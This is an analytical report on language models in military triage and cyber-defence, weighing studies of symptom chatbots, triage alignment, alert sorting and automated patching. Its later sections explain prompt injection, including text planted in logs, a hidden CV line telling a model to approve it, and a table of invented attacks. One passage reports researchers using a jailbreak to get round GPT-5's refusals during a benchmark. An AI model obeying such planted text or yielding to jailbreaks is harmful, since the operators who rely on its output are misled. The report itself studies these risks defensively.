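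Take an invented case with 100 casualties, 20 of whom need immediate care, and 15 evacuation places. Tool A has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. Its specificity is 85 per cent, so it correctly leaves 68 of the other 80 unflagged but flags 12 who could have waited. Thirty people now compete for 15 places. Tool B is more sparing with its flags, and it makes the same total number of errors:

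| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92.5% |
| Urgent casualties missed | 2 | 8 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| People flagged for 15 places | 30 | 18 |
| Urgent casualties evacuated if staff pick at random from those flagged | 9 on average | 10 on average |
| Urgent casualties evacuated if a medic re-examines those flagged and picks correctly | 15 | 12 |

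Which tool is better depends on what people do with the list. If staff have no time to re-examine anyone, Tool B does slightly better, because fewer false alarms take up places. If a medic can check everyone on the list, Tool A is clearly better, because Tool B's eight missed casualties are among the 82 people whom nobody plans to look at again. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences, and a tool that flagged nobody would still score 80 per cent.

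Choosing between these errors is partly a value judgment. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats a triage decision as a combination of two things: the probability $p$ that the patient has a true emergency, and a ratio $R$ for how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. Referring the patient does less expected harm than not referring when

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + R}$$

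If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral, a patient should be referred whenever the chance of an emergency is above 10 per cent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A low threshold makes sense in a civilian clinic, where a needless referral mostly wastes time and money. When 30 people compete for 15 evacuation places, the same threshold becomes dangerous, because a needless evacuation can take a place from someone who dies without it.

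In the paper's method, testers ask a model for its probability and its recommendation in separate conversations, then work out what ratio the recommendation implies. The test material included 576 versions of emergency-care cases, 64 of them true emergencies. A user can then steer the model by describing the priorities in ordinary words, or take only the model's probability and apply a threshold outside the model. An outside threshold works only if the model's probabilities are sound, but it is easier to audit, since an officer can write the number down and change it when more helicopters arrive.

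### People asking a chatbot about their symptoms

The strongest evidence on self-assessment comes from a civilian study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed beforehand on the right choice for each scenario.

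Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and named relevant conditions more often.

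To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

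Triage depends on judging urgency. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, and the chatbots did not significantly change that. The models were also much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions, even when given the full scenario.

A military buyer that saves money by testing a chatbot on patients played by a second language model may overestimate how safe the chatbot is. Bean and colleagues also ran their test with simulated patients, which chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time, well above the rate for human participants. How hard a case was for the simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for people.

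The trial took place in autumn 2024, and current models would probably do better alone. It is less clear that people using them would do better, since much of the trouble came from information that users left out. The participants were also healthy people reading a script, so the trial did not include the motives service members have for misreporting symptoms. A pilot may play down dizziness that could ground her, and a recruit who dreads tomorrow's march may exaggerate his symptoms.

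### Ranking patients at a clinic

A nurse in an emergency department starts with the chief complaint, the main reason the patient gives for coming, and then takes vital signs and a short history. Earlier tests gave language models the nurse's finished record. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) revealed the nurse's conversation with the patient bit by bit and asked the models to rate the urgency as it went on. The models settled on a rating from the chief complaint and made poor use of later information.

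A soldier might report a sore shoulder and then mention that he is sweating and short of breath. A nurse would start to consider a heart problem, but a model that bases its ranking on the shoulder may put him near the bottom of the list. The test was a civilian one, but the problem would also matter in any military clinic that ranks written requests, which may contain little beyond the chief complaint. A longer form won't help much if the model does not use the extra answers.

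### Tests on casualties

Most tests of language models on mass-casualty cases use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a civilian protocol for disasters. Anyone who can walk is classed as minor. The responder checks the others for breathing, circulation and the ability to follow a simple command, and a bad result on any of these puts the casualty in the immediate group. Someone who does not breathe even after the responder opens the airway goes into the dead or expectant group instead. Everyone else is classed as delayed.

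Gan, Uddin and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage*, compared an early ChatGPT with medical students and tested it again after teaching it the START triage method. A much larger experiment, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, tested GPT-4 on 391 written cases. Five disaster-medicine physicians wrote nine versions of the instructions, and the researchers ran each combination of case and instructions ten times, for a total of 35,190 simulated triages. The repeated runs show how much the answer varies by chance, and comparing the nine versions shows how much it depends on who wrote the instructions. Both matter because two medics with identical casualties would expect the same answer. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) generates artificial START cases for larger evaluations of this kind.

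These experiments cannot show that a model triages better than the protocol it is scored against. In the GPT-4 experiment, the right answer for each case was the START category that specialists had assigned, so a perfect score would mean only that the model had followed START perfectly. START can be badly wrong. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 American study in which Bhalla and colleagues applied START to 100 injured patients. It under-triaged 33 per cent, over-triaged 12 per cent, and identified only 13.8 per cent of the patients who belonged in the immediate category. A language model that followed START perfectly would have made the same mistakes on those patients, although one study of 100 people cannot settle how good START is.

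Written cases also leave out the hard part of the job, because they include the breathing rate and pulse that a medic would have to measure. With those measurements, a medic can apply START in seconds without a computer. A language model would have to help in some other way, such as by tracking 30 casualties as their conditions change or extracting details from garbled radio reports, and START tests don't measure either ability.

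Other work on military guidelines uses models that can interpret pictures. Tactical Combat Casualty Care is the American military's guidelines for treating the wounded in battle. *TC3-VLM* describes how a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was trained further on questions and answers made from the images and soundtracks of public videos about these guidelines. The trained model did substantially better than general-purpose ones on automatic measures, and clinicians also assessed it. Its small size could be useful at the front, where a medic may have no connection to a data centre. The paper presents the model as a step towards training and reference aids, and makes any use in the field conditional on rigorous validation by clinicians and real-world evaluation.

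*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) adds a set of test questions based on the official guidelines and publishes the code for building and scoring it. But a model that correctly answers questions about applying a tourniquet may still be wrong about which of two bleeding people a medic should reach first.

### In the Moment

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, runs a programme called In the Moment on decisions where trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its researchers study whether people would delegate such decisions to a system whose priorities match their own. They call this match "alignment". Because it is measured against one person's priorities, a system aligned with one medic may be misaligned with another.

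Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, produced 62 triage scenarios for testing this. Each has a short story, a question and several defensible choices, which the writers labelled as high or low on one of six attributes:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules even when an exception looks sensible
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions
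- risk aversion, or preferring a safer result to a better average one
- continuing care, or staying with the current patient
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well
- utilitarianism, or trying to save the most people

The researchers aligned a model by describing the attribute in its instructions, for example by telling it to value fairness highly. They then measured how often it picked the choice with the matching label. They also tried a voting method, in which the model answered five times under instructions for high fairness and five times under instructions for low fairness. When the target was high fairness, each of the first five answers counted as a vote for the choice the model picked, and each of the other five as a vote against it.

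Without such instructions, Llama 2 13B matched the high targets 49.4 per cent of the time and the low targets 50.6 per cent. The two figures must average about 50 because the same answer counts as right for one target and wrong for the other, so they don't show that the model was guessing. With instructions, the scores rose to 79.6 and 76.1 per cent, and adding voting raised them to 83.0 and 86.4. Falcon 7B scored only 46.5 and 48.9 per cent with both techniques, so the approach does not work on every model.

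Newer models brought no clear improvement. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) ran the same scenarios with instructions but without voting. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.1 per cent, and Mistral 7B, a tenth of its size, averaged 75.0. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to judge which human values bear on a choice, scored highest at 82.6. Small differences mean little with so few scenarios. Protocol focus, for example, has only three, each run for the high and the low target, so one changed answer moves its score by about 17 percentage points. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has since used the six attributes, again in high and low versions, as test targets in military triage. All these models are old by late 2026.

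The labels were designed to be obvious to people, so the scores mainly measure how well a model follows an instruction about values, not whether it should. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model treats the thief first when it has no special instructions, but when told to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". If the thief were a wounded enemy soldier, the second answer would break the Geneva rule on the order of treatment.

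### Whether medics delegate to a system that agrees with them

DARPA's evaluation team later tried the idea on military medical staff. McVay, de Visser and colleagues reported the results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* for 64 of the 75 people recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of those recruited were combat medics. Participants first worked through scenarios that measured four attributes: how much they favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favoured their own unit, how much weight they gave to their own safety, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. They then saw the decisions of several AI systems, some set to match their own priorities and some not, and rated how much they trusted each system.

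Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22. Squaring that figure suggests that alignment explains roughly 5 per cent of the differences in trust. The result on delegation was stronger. Medics who had to choose between an aligned system and a baseline one chose the aligned system 85 per cent of the time, though this doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Two of the listed researchers are from Kitware, a contractor that built some of the programme's systems, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable.

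The UK has run a similar trial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from the defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, reports that participants at Colchester and Brize Norton sorted simulated casualties in October 2025, first on desktop computers and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the choices of a "lead medic" and decided whether to delegate to that medic, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this keeps prejudice for or against machines from affecting the result, so the trial can isolate the effect of shared priorities. However, it also means that the trial measures willingness to delegate to a like-minded colleague, which may be quite different from willingness to delegate to software. The story gives no results.

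DARPA's ambitions go beyond decision support. DARPA (2022) originally planned a first phase on small-unit triage and a second on mass-casualty events. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. It describes the aim as delegation with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises the individual decision. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent.

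The argument for delegating is that medics are scarce. One medic may have more casualties than he can examine, and if enemy fire keeps helicopters away, he may have to look after them for many hours and sort them again as they get better or worse. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives a civilian parallel from the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, when a small team at one hospital received more than 200 gunshot patients within hours. The paper argues that some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for human oversight. Dstl hopes that a system using an experienced medic's principles could help less experienced people treat larger groups faster. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source reports any time or lives saved.

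In their own experiment, Smith and colleagues showed AI triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of higher trust in the AI were 1.87 times as great when its decisions agreed with the participants' own. Because the participants were untrained, their agreement with the AI was not good evidence that it was right. Explanations of the AI's choices helped most when participants already agreed with it. Such trust could lead a medic to accept a bad decision because he would have made the same one.

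Defenders of the programme can fairly say that some triage questions have no medical answer. If two casualties have equal injuries and equal chances of survival, statistics can't determine who should go first, and an experienced medic's priorities are a reasonable guide. But the programme also studies choices that affect how many people live, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones. Experts who disagree about such a choice can't all be equally right in a given situation, and a system that copies one of them will also copy that expert's mistakes.

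The In the Moment studies used written scenarios and simulated casualties, not real patients, so they can't show whether the system's choices would make anyone more likely to survive. Kitware already generates its artificial patients with a physiology simulator, the Pulse Physiology Engine. As a first check, researchers could use such a simulator to play out the medic's and the system's choices on the same casualties and count how many survive under each.

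## What can language models do for cyber-defence, and where do they fail?

Network defenders also do triage, but their queue is much longer than a medic's and almost everything in it is harmless. Sensors raise an alert when activity matches a rule for suspicious behaviour, such as a log-in from an unusual country or a computer probing its neighbours. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches the network, decide which alerts are real attacks. They investigate those, repair the software flaw the attacker used, report to whoever is in charge, and change the network to keep the attacker out. Language models can help with all these jobs, but the effects of a mistake may range from wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time to disconnecting a headquarters.

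### Sorting alerts

To sort alerts, a language model reads each one, usually with some of the traffic or log entries behind it, and labels it a real attack or a false alarm. An analyst loses a few minutes if the model forwards a harmless alert, but an intruder may stay on the network for weeks if it closes a real one.

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even a very accurate model raises mostly false alarms. Take an invented network with 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and a model that catches 99 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged alert is real is

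$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 per cent.

The model is still useful, because analysts have about 1,010 alerts to read instead of 100,000. At ten minutes each, that is 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 110 alerts, which three people could handle.

The roughly 99,000 alerts that the model doesn't flag are the bigger danger. If it closes them without human review, it misses one real intrusion about every ten days. Analysts who re-read 1,000 randomly chosen closed alerts a day would expect to find a missed intrusion only about once in 2.7 years. A better check is to plant known attacks among the alerts and count how many the model closes. Some of these tests should try to mislead the model, because an attacker may be able to write instructions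 into the logs it reads (prompt injection).

The same model can look far better on a test set with a larger share of real alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia University in Montreal and Canada's military research agency, presents a test for models that do a junior analyst's work. Of its 135 alerts, 55 are real. On that mix, about 99 per cent of the invented model's alarms would be correct, compared with 1 per cent on the invented network. Buyers therefore need separate figures for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to apply to their own traffic.

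### Investigating an incident

An investigation starts from an alert. The model gets access to logs or copies of files and has to work out which computers the attacker reached, how, and what happened on them. If it overlooks one computer, the clean-up leaves the attacker inside. If it matches an address to the wrong device, the wrong person comes under suspicion.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a civilian field study of how analysts use such a tool in real work. Two doctoral students worked shifts as junior analysts in a large university's security centre. Over 14 months they built an agent for the work they were doing, and for the last four months they let experienced colleagues use it.

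The agent reads the alert and checks outside reputation services to see whether the suspicious internet address is known to be malicious. It then searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted that address, matches the computer to a registered device, and looks up the device's owner. Each search depends on the result of the last one. Analysts previously did this by copying values from one browser tab to another. The agent drafts a report in the analysts' existing format, with screenshots of the results of each search.

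Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time, although this figure relied on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. Reuse doesn't prove accuracy, since a busy analyst can paste in a wrong finding. Use was also voluntary, so analysts may have used the agent only for tickets that suited it. The researchers concluded that making output easy to check encouraged adoption more than accuracy alone did.

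The agent had read-only access to the centre's systems and chose from a fixed list of searches, so a bad run wasted an investigation but did no other damage. It ran on the centre's own hardware, which kept names and internal addresses off outside servers. Both design choices would suit a military network.

Benchmarks measure accuracy more directly, because the testers know the answers. In ExCyTIn-Bench, a model investigates eight simulated attacks on a fictional company by querying 57 tables of logs. Microsoft (2025) reported an average score of 56.2 per cent for GPT-5 in October 2025. Its researchers helped to build the test, and the company sells AI security products. The 2026 version of *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest score found so far, 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5.

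That score can include partial credit for wrong answers, so the model answered at most 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last clue before the solution, 0.16 if it contains the clue before that, and so on. The same model scored 0.825 on an email fraud but 0.491 on an intrusion that a human attacker directed step by step. According to *DiagChain* (2026), a newer benchmark, results on ExCyTIn-Bench also vary with the length of the trail and the amount of data to search.

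Jajodia and colleagues tested whether models could finish a whole investigation. They took 25 incidents, with 229 questions in all, from websites that train junior analysts. They rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For instance, "Which address carried out the port scan?" implies that a scan took place, so they instead asked whether there was any evidence of one.

The best of 11 models answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents. Each incident has about nine questions, and small error rates add up across them as they do across an agent's steps. If errors were independent, a model that was 88 per cent accurate on each question would complete only about a third of the incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when examining copies of computers' memory, answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly in easy incidents but 33 per cent in hard ones. GPT-5 rejected some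 of the work as a breach of its supplier's rules, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round such rules, to complete the test.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, includes 609 multiple-choice questions about logs of malicious programs run in a sealed environment. The models answered 23 to 34 per cent correctly. These scores understate the models' ability, because a question can have up to ten options and the model must select every correct one and no others, so guessing would score close to zero. On questions about published threat reports, models scored 43 to 53 per cent when they read the pages as images and five to ten points more when they received the extracted text. A unit that uses such a model could get that improvement just by giving it text instead of images.

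Results from the two benchmarks differ on how much it helps to let a model reason at length before answering. On CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues found that it helped much less than it does in mathematics or coding. On ExCyTIn-Bench, Microsoft reported that GPT-5's performance fell by nearly 19 per cent with less reasoning. The results probably differ because CyberSOCEval gives the model the evidence, while ExCyTIn-Bench requires it to plan a search.

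All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would have to score much higher before anyone could accept their findings without checking them.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Here the model receives a program's source code. It produces an input that triggers a flaw, to prove the flaw exists, and a patch, which is a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. A false report wastes a developer's time, but a bad patch is worse because it may break the software or leave the flaw in place while everyone believes it is fixed.

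The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source software used in infrastructure and health care, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. The models read the code, suggested where flaws might be, wrote inputs that random changes were unlikely to produce, and drafted patches. The systems then rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and, in most cases, ran the software's own tests.

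Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. A defender using only one of the systems should expect less, because these totals include every flaw that any of the seven dealt with. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them.

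Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' data. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs. These figures may differ from DARPA's because some findings were still awaiting disclosure when DARPA announced its totals. Fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, and the researchers gave the language models most of the credit for these.

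DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one success: a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle that links such findings. The cost per repaired flaw was much higher. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired. This figure is too high for a single system, since seven teams were duplicating one another's work, and it leaves out the cost of building the systems. It may still be a low price for repairing a serious flaw.

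Patching was the weak point. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Two people then spent two person-weeks reviewing every patch that passed the automatic checks, and judged 38 per cent of one agent's and 46 per cent of the other's to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by ending an endless loop after an arbitrary number of rounds. One patch to a program that unpacks archives changed where links inside the archive pointed, when it should only have checked that they were safe.

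The finalists mostly did better. The winner's patches were 84 per cent accurate and the runner-up's 79 per cent, but two other teams scored below a third, largely because they made bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. A maintainer who installed all the winner's patches without reading them would have installed a wrong one about one time in six.

Reliability over several days was also a problem. The systems that placed second and third stopped working after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A military that relied on a system like these to defend its network would need someone to check that it was still running.

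DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for using their systems on important software outside the competition, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Newer models are also cheap to run. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a separate test of finding and patching flaws, a model called Wonder had the top score on 5 November 2026, with 80.36 per cent at $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.25 per cent at 13 cents per test.

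Armed forces use a lot of open-source software, so they benefit from these repairs whoever makes them. Their own programs may be harder to repair automatically. The projects used in the final came with build tools and harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs into the code. The organisers did not score five projects that lacked harnesses. A supply program written for one navy decades ago may have no harness and few tests, and someone would have to write them before anyone could check an automatic repair.

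### Writing reports

A language model can turn an analyst's notes, logs or a finished investigation into a ticket, an incident summary or a briefing for a commander. A wrong or missing detail can mislead people who never see the evidence. If a summary covers an intruder's access to a logistics server but leaves out that he also copied a password file, a commander may reopen the network too early.

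Banstola and colleagues describe a study in which Kramer and colleagues tested summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could take less effort and be more readable and consistent. Analysts also seem to prefer working with models this way in their jobs. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting raw data and improving their wording, and made the decisions themselves.

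The US Army uses a language model for briefings. Army Cyber Command collects network data on a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. It has added NimbusAI, which runs workflows on the data, and GuardianGPT, a chatbot. According to the US Army's *Speed as a weapon*, soldiers can ask questions about the data in ordinary language and turn it into briefings for commanders. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, said it lets one analyst "act as many". The article gives no error rates or time measurements. The missing error rate matters more if one analyst now does the work of several, because each finding gets less of that analyst's attention.

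### The 101st Airborne agent

The Army's best-known figure for time saved in cyber work comes from Captain Ryan Hetrick, whose team built the tool. He leads the GenAI Task Force, which sends technical staff to military units to build AI tools with them. He told a conference in November 2026 that his team had built an agent while working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and that it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Hetrick has also spent a year and a half leading AI integration for US Cyber Command, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

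But MeriTalk's account of his talk doesn't identify the workflow, which could have been an investigation, a compliance check or a report. The 100 hours might be one person's labour, a team's combined labour, or the time from start to finish, including days spent waiting for approval. The account also doesn't say how many times the agent was run, whether the 15 hours included checking, or whether the agent's output was as accurate as the soldiers'.

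An 85 per cent saving is much larger than the 30 to 50 per cent at the university, though the jobs may have had little in common. If the 100 hours were mostly spent copying data between systems, the figure is quite believable. Hetrick's team and the university researchers both built their tools alongside the people who would use them, and the university study gives some reason to think that this helps.

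The division could easily arrange a fair test by giving the same ten past cases to soldiers with the agent and soldiers without it. It could count the hours each group spends, including time spent checking, and have someone outside the task force grade the results.

### Changing a live network

After an investigation, the model receives the findings and a list of permitted actions, such as disconnecting a computer, disabling an account or blocking an address. The action it chooses takes effect at once. If the findings are wrong, the defender disrupts its own operations, as an attacker would. In a headquarters, for example, the disabled account might belong to the officer arranging a medical evacuation.

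The argument for letting defensive software act without human approval is that attackers use software too. An automated attack could try a stolen password on hundreds of computers while an analyst is opening the ticket. If approval takes ten minutes and the attack takes two, the approval comes too late. *Speed as a weapon* describes speed as the Army's main weapon in cyber-defence, but gives no measurements of how fast either side acts.

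Tests of attacking ability support part of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates models for the British government, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that capability was growing faster than earlier trends had suggested. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. Defenders should therefore expect more capable automated attacks. But an attacker can fail 20 times and still succeed on the next try, so high scores on attack tasks are no evidence that a model can work as a defensive tool, which has to leave thousands of uncompromised computers alone every day.

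If the model in the invented network disconnected a computer for every alert it flagged, without further investigation, it would wrongly disconnect about 1,000 a day to stop 10 intrusions. Under the threshold rule for referring patients, acting at once on a flag with a 1 per cent chance of being right makes sense only if responding late to a real attack is about 100 times as bad as a wrong disconnection. If a quick investigation raises the chance to 50 per cent, acting makes sense as long as a late response would be worse than a wrong disconnection.

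So a language model may be most useful for speeding up the investigation. An agent that can only read, like the university's, could gather the evidence by the time an analyst sits down, and the analyst could then approve the disconnection with one click. That is still too slow for an attack that does its damage in seconds, but a language model acting without approval may also be too slow. The top model in Vals AI's test took nearly 14 minutes per task, although finding and patching a flaw is a bigger job than judging an alert. Fixed rules, which security teams already use to automate some responses, can block a known attack almost immediately.

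When no rule covers an attack, software could reasonably act alone if the action is easy to reverse and the computer is not critical. For example, it could isolate an office laptop for 15 minutes while an analyst looks. Commanders could list the systems that the software must never touch, and limit how many computers it can disconnect in an hour, so that one fault can't shut down a base. Army Cyber Command's governance board would do better to approve specific unsupervised actions than whole agents, since the same agent might safely block an outside address but be dangerous with a firewall.

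None of the benchmarks described here lets a model change a network that people are using. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests agents on the aftermath of a break-in, comes close, but the agents work on a copy of a disk and write a report with proposed remedies, so a bad proposal disconnects nobody. Armed forces could measure the risk of an agent disconnecting users themselves by running one on live alerts for a few months without letting it act, recording every action it would have taken, and counting how many people each mistake would have cut off.

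## What if an opponent deceives the system, or it exceeds its instructions?

Running an agent on live alerts without letting it act would show how often it makes mistakes on ordinary traffic, but not how it behaves when an opponent plants misleading text or when it tries to get around an obstacle.

### Why a language model can't keep data apart from orders

Most software can treat commands and data differently. A database command, for example, can reserve a slot for a customer's name, and the database treats whatever someone types there as a name and never runs it. Attackers used to type commands into such fields to make databases run them, a technique called SQL injection. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare, largely because developers adopted this separation.

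A language model does not process instructions separately from data. When an analyst asks for a summary of a log, the software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the log entries into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it. A log entry worded like an instruction can therefore change the output much as a real instruction would. Using text in this way is called prompt injection, and an attacker can do it without access to the model by putting text into something the model will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

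Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training a model to favour their instructions over anything in the data, and by marking outside text as data. But the marks are just more tokens, and the training only changes probabilities. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

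Even a good filter does little against a patient opponent. If an invented filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and the opponent makes 300 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

An opponent who learns from each failure would probably need fewer attempts, but failures leave traces. David C recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs, along with failed attempts to use its tools, because defenders may then spot an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

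### Attacks on the model and ordinary deception

An opponent can also change the information the model works from without tampering with the model itself. The invented examples below show how each kind of interference might affect three military uses.

| | Prompt injection | Altered reference document | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log summary | Text planted in a log leads the model to leave out an intrusion | Someone adds a hostile address to the approved list, so the summary calls its traffic routine | An intruder stages a noisy attack as a distraction, and the summary describes it accurately |
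| Medical record search | A line in an outside clinic's letter leads the model to omit an allergy | Someone changes a dose in the drug guide, and the model quotes it | A patient conceals a fainting episode, and the search correctly finds no mention of one |
| Stock estimate | A note in a delivery file leads the model to ignore a shortage | Someone lowers a lorry's listed fuel consumption, so every estimate comes out too low | A depot reports 40,000 litres but holds 4,000, and the model adds the figure correctly |

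One way to tell an attack on the model from ordinary deception is to ask whether the same material would fool a competent clerk. A clerk who found a sentence in a delivery file telling him to ignore a shortage would call his supervisor, so a model that follows the sentence has failed in a way peculiar to language models. But the clerk would have included the depot's false figure in his total, as the model did. Armies have long deceived each other this way, for example with dummy tanks that a pilot counts and reports in good faith. A better model would not help much against such deception, but a second source would, such as delivery receipts or a soldier's dipstick reading.

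An altered drug guide would fool the clerk too, but software can detect the alteration. The publisher can compute a short code from the approved file. Editing the file changes the code, so the search program can refuse any file whose code doesn't match. The publisher has to keep the list of correct codes where an intruder can't change it. The check can't detect an error that was in the file when somebody approved it.

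A language model could make ordinary deception more effective by leaving signs of doubt out of its summaries. A depot might report "about 40,000 litres, not checked since Tuesday", and a summary for a commander might say only "40,000 litres". Keeping the time and source of each figure would add a few words to the summary and give the commander a reason to ask for a recount.

### Secrets that no single document contains

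A model can reveal secrets even if nobody has tampered with anything. In Garrett Lee's hypothetical example, a logistics query reveals the force's weak points. Suppose maintenance records show that nine of a company's 14 lorries need new gearboxes, the supply system shows the gearboxes arriving in 11 weeks, and the deployment schedule has the company leaving in six. An enemy could do little with any one of these facts, but together they show that the company will leave with five working lorries. A model that combines these records for every unit produces a list of targets.

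Access controls don't catch this, because they only check whether the user may open each document, and here the user may open all of them. The answer is a new text that nobody has classified. The principle that a combination of harmless items can need protection is much older than language models. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an earlier US executive order under which a compilation of unclassified items could be classified if it revealed an additional connection that needed protection. But someone has to notice the connection, and Rollings and Oard point out in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* that checking for it by hand is so expensive that large quantities of harmless information go unreviewed and therefore unreleased.

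Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, said in February 2024 that combining unclassified data could reveal secrets even before generative AI. He was concerned about how fast language models work and how much information they can reach, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). He named maintenance manuals among the material that can reveal too much when combined. He also said that an apparently secret statement may be a hallucination, which complicates classifying a model's output. His team was then writing a classification guide for language models.

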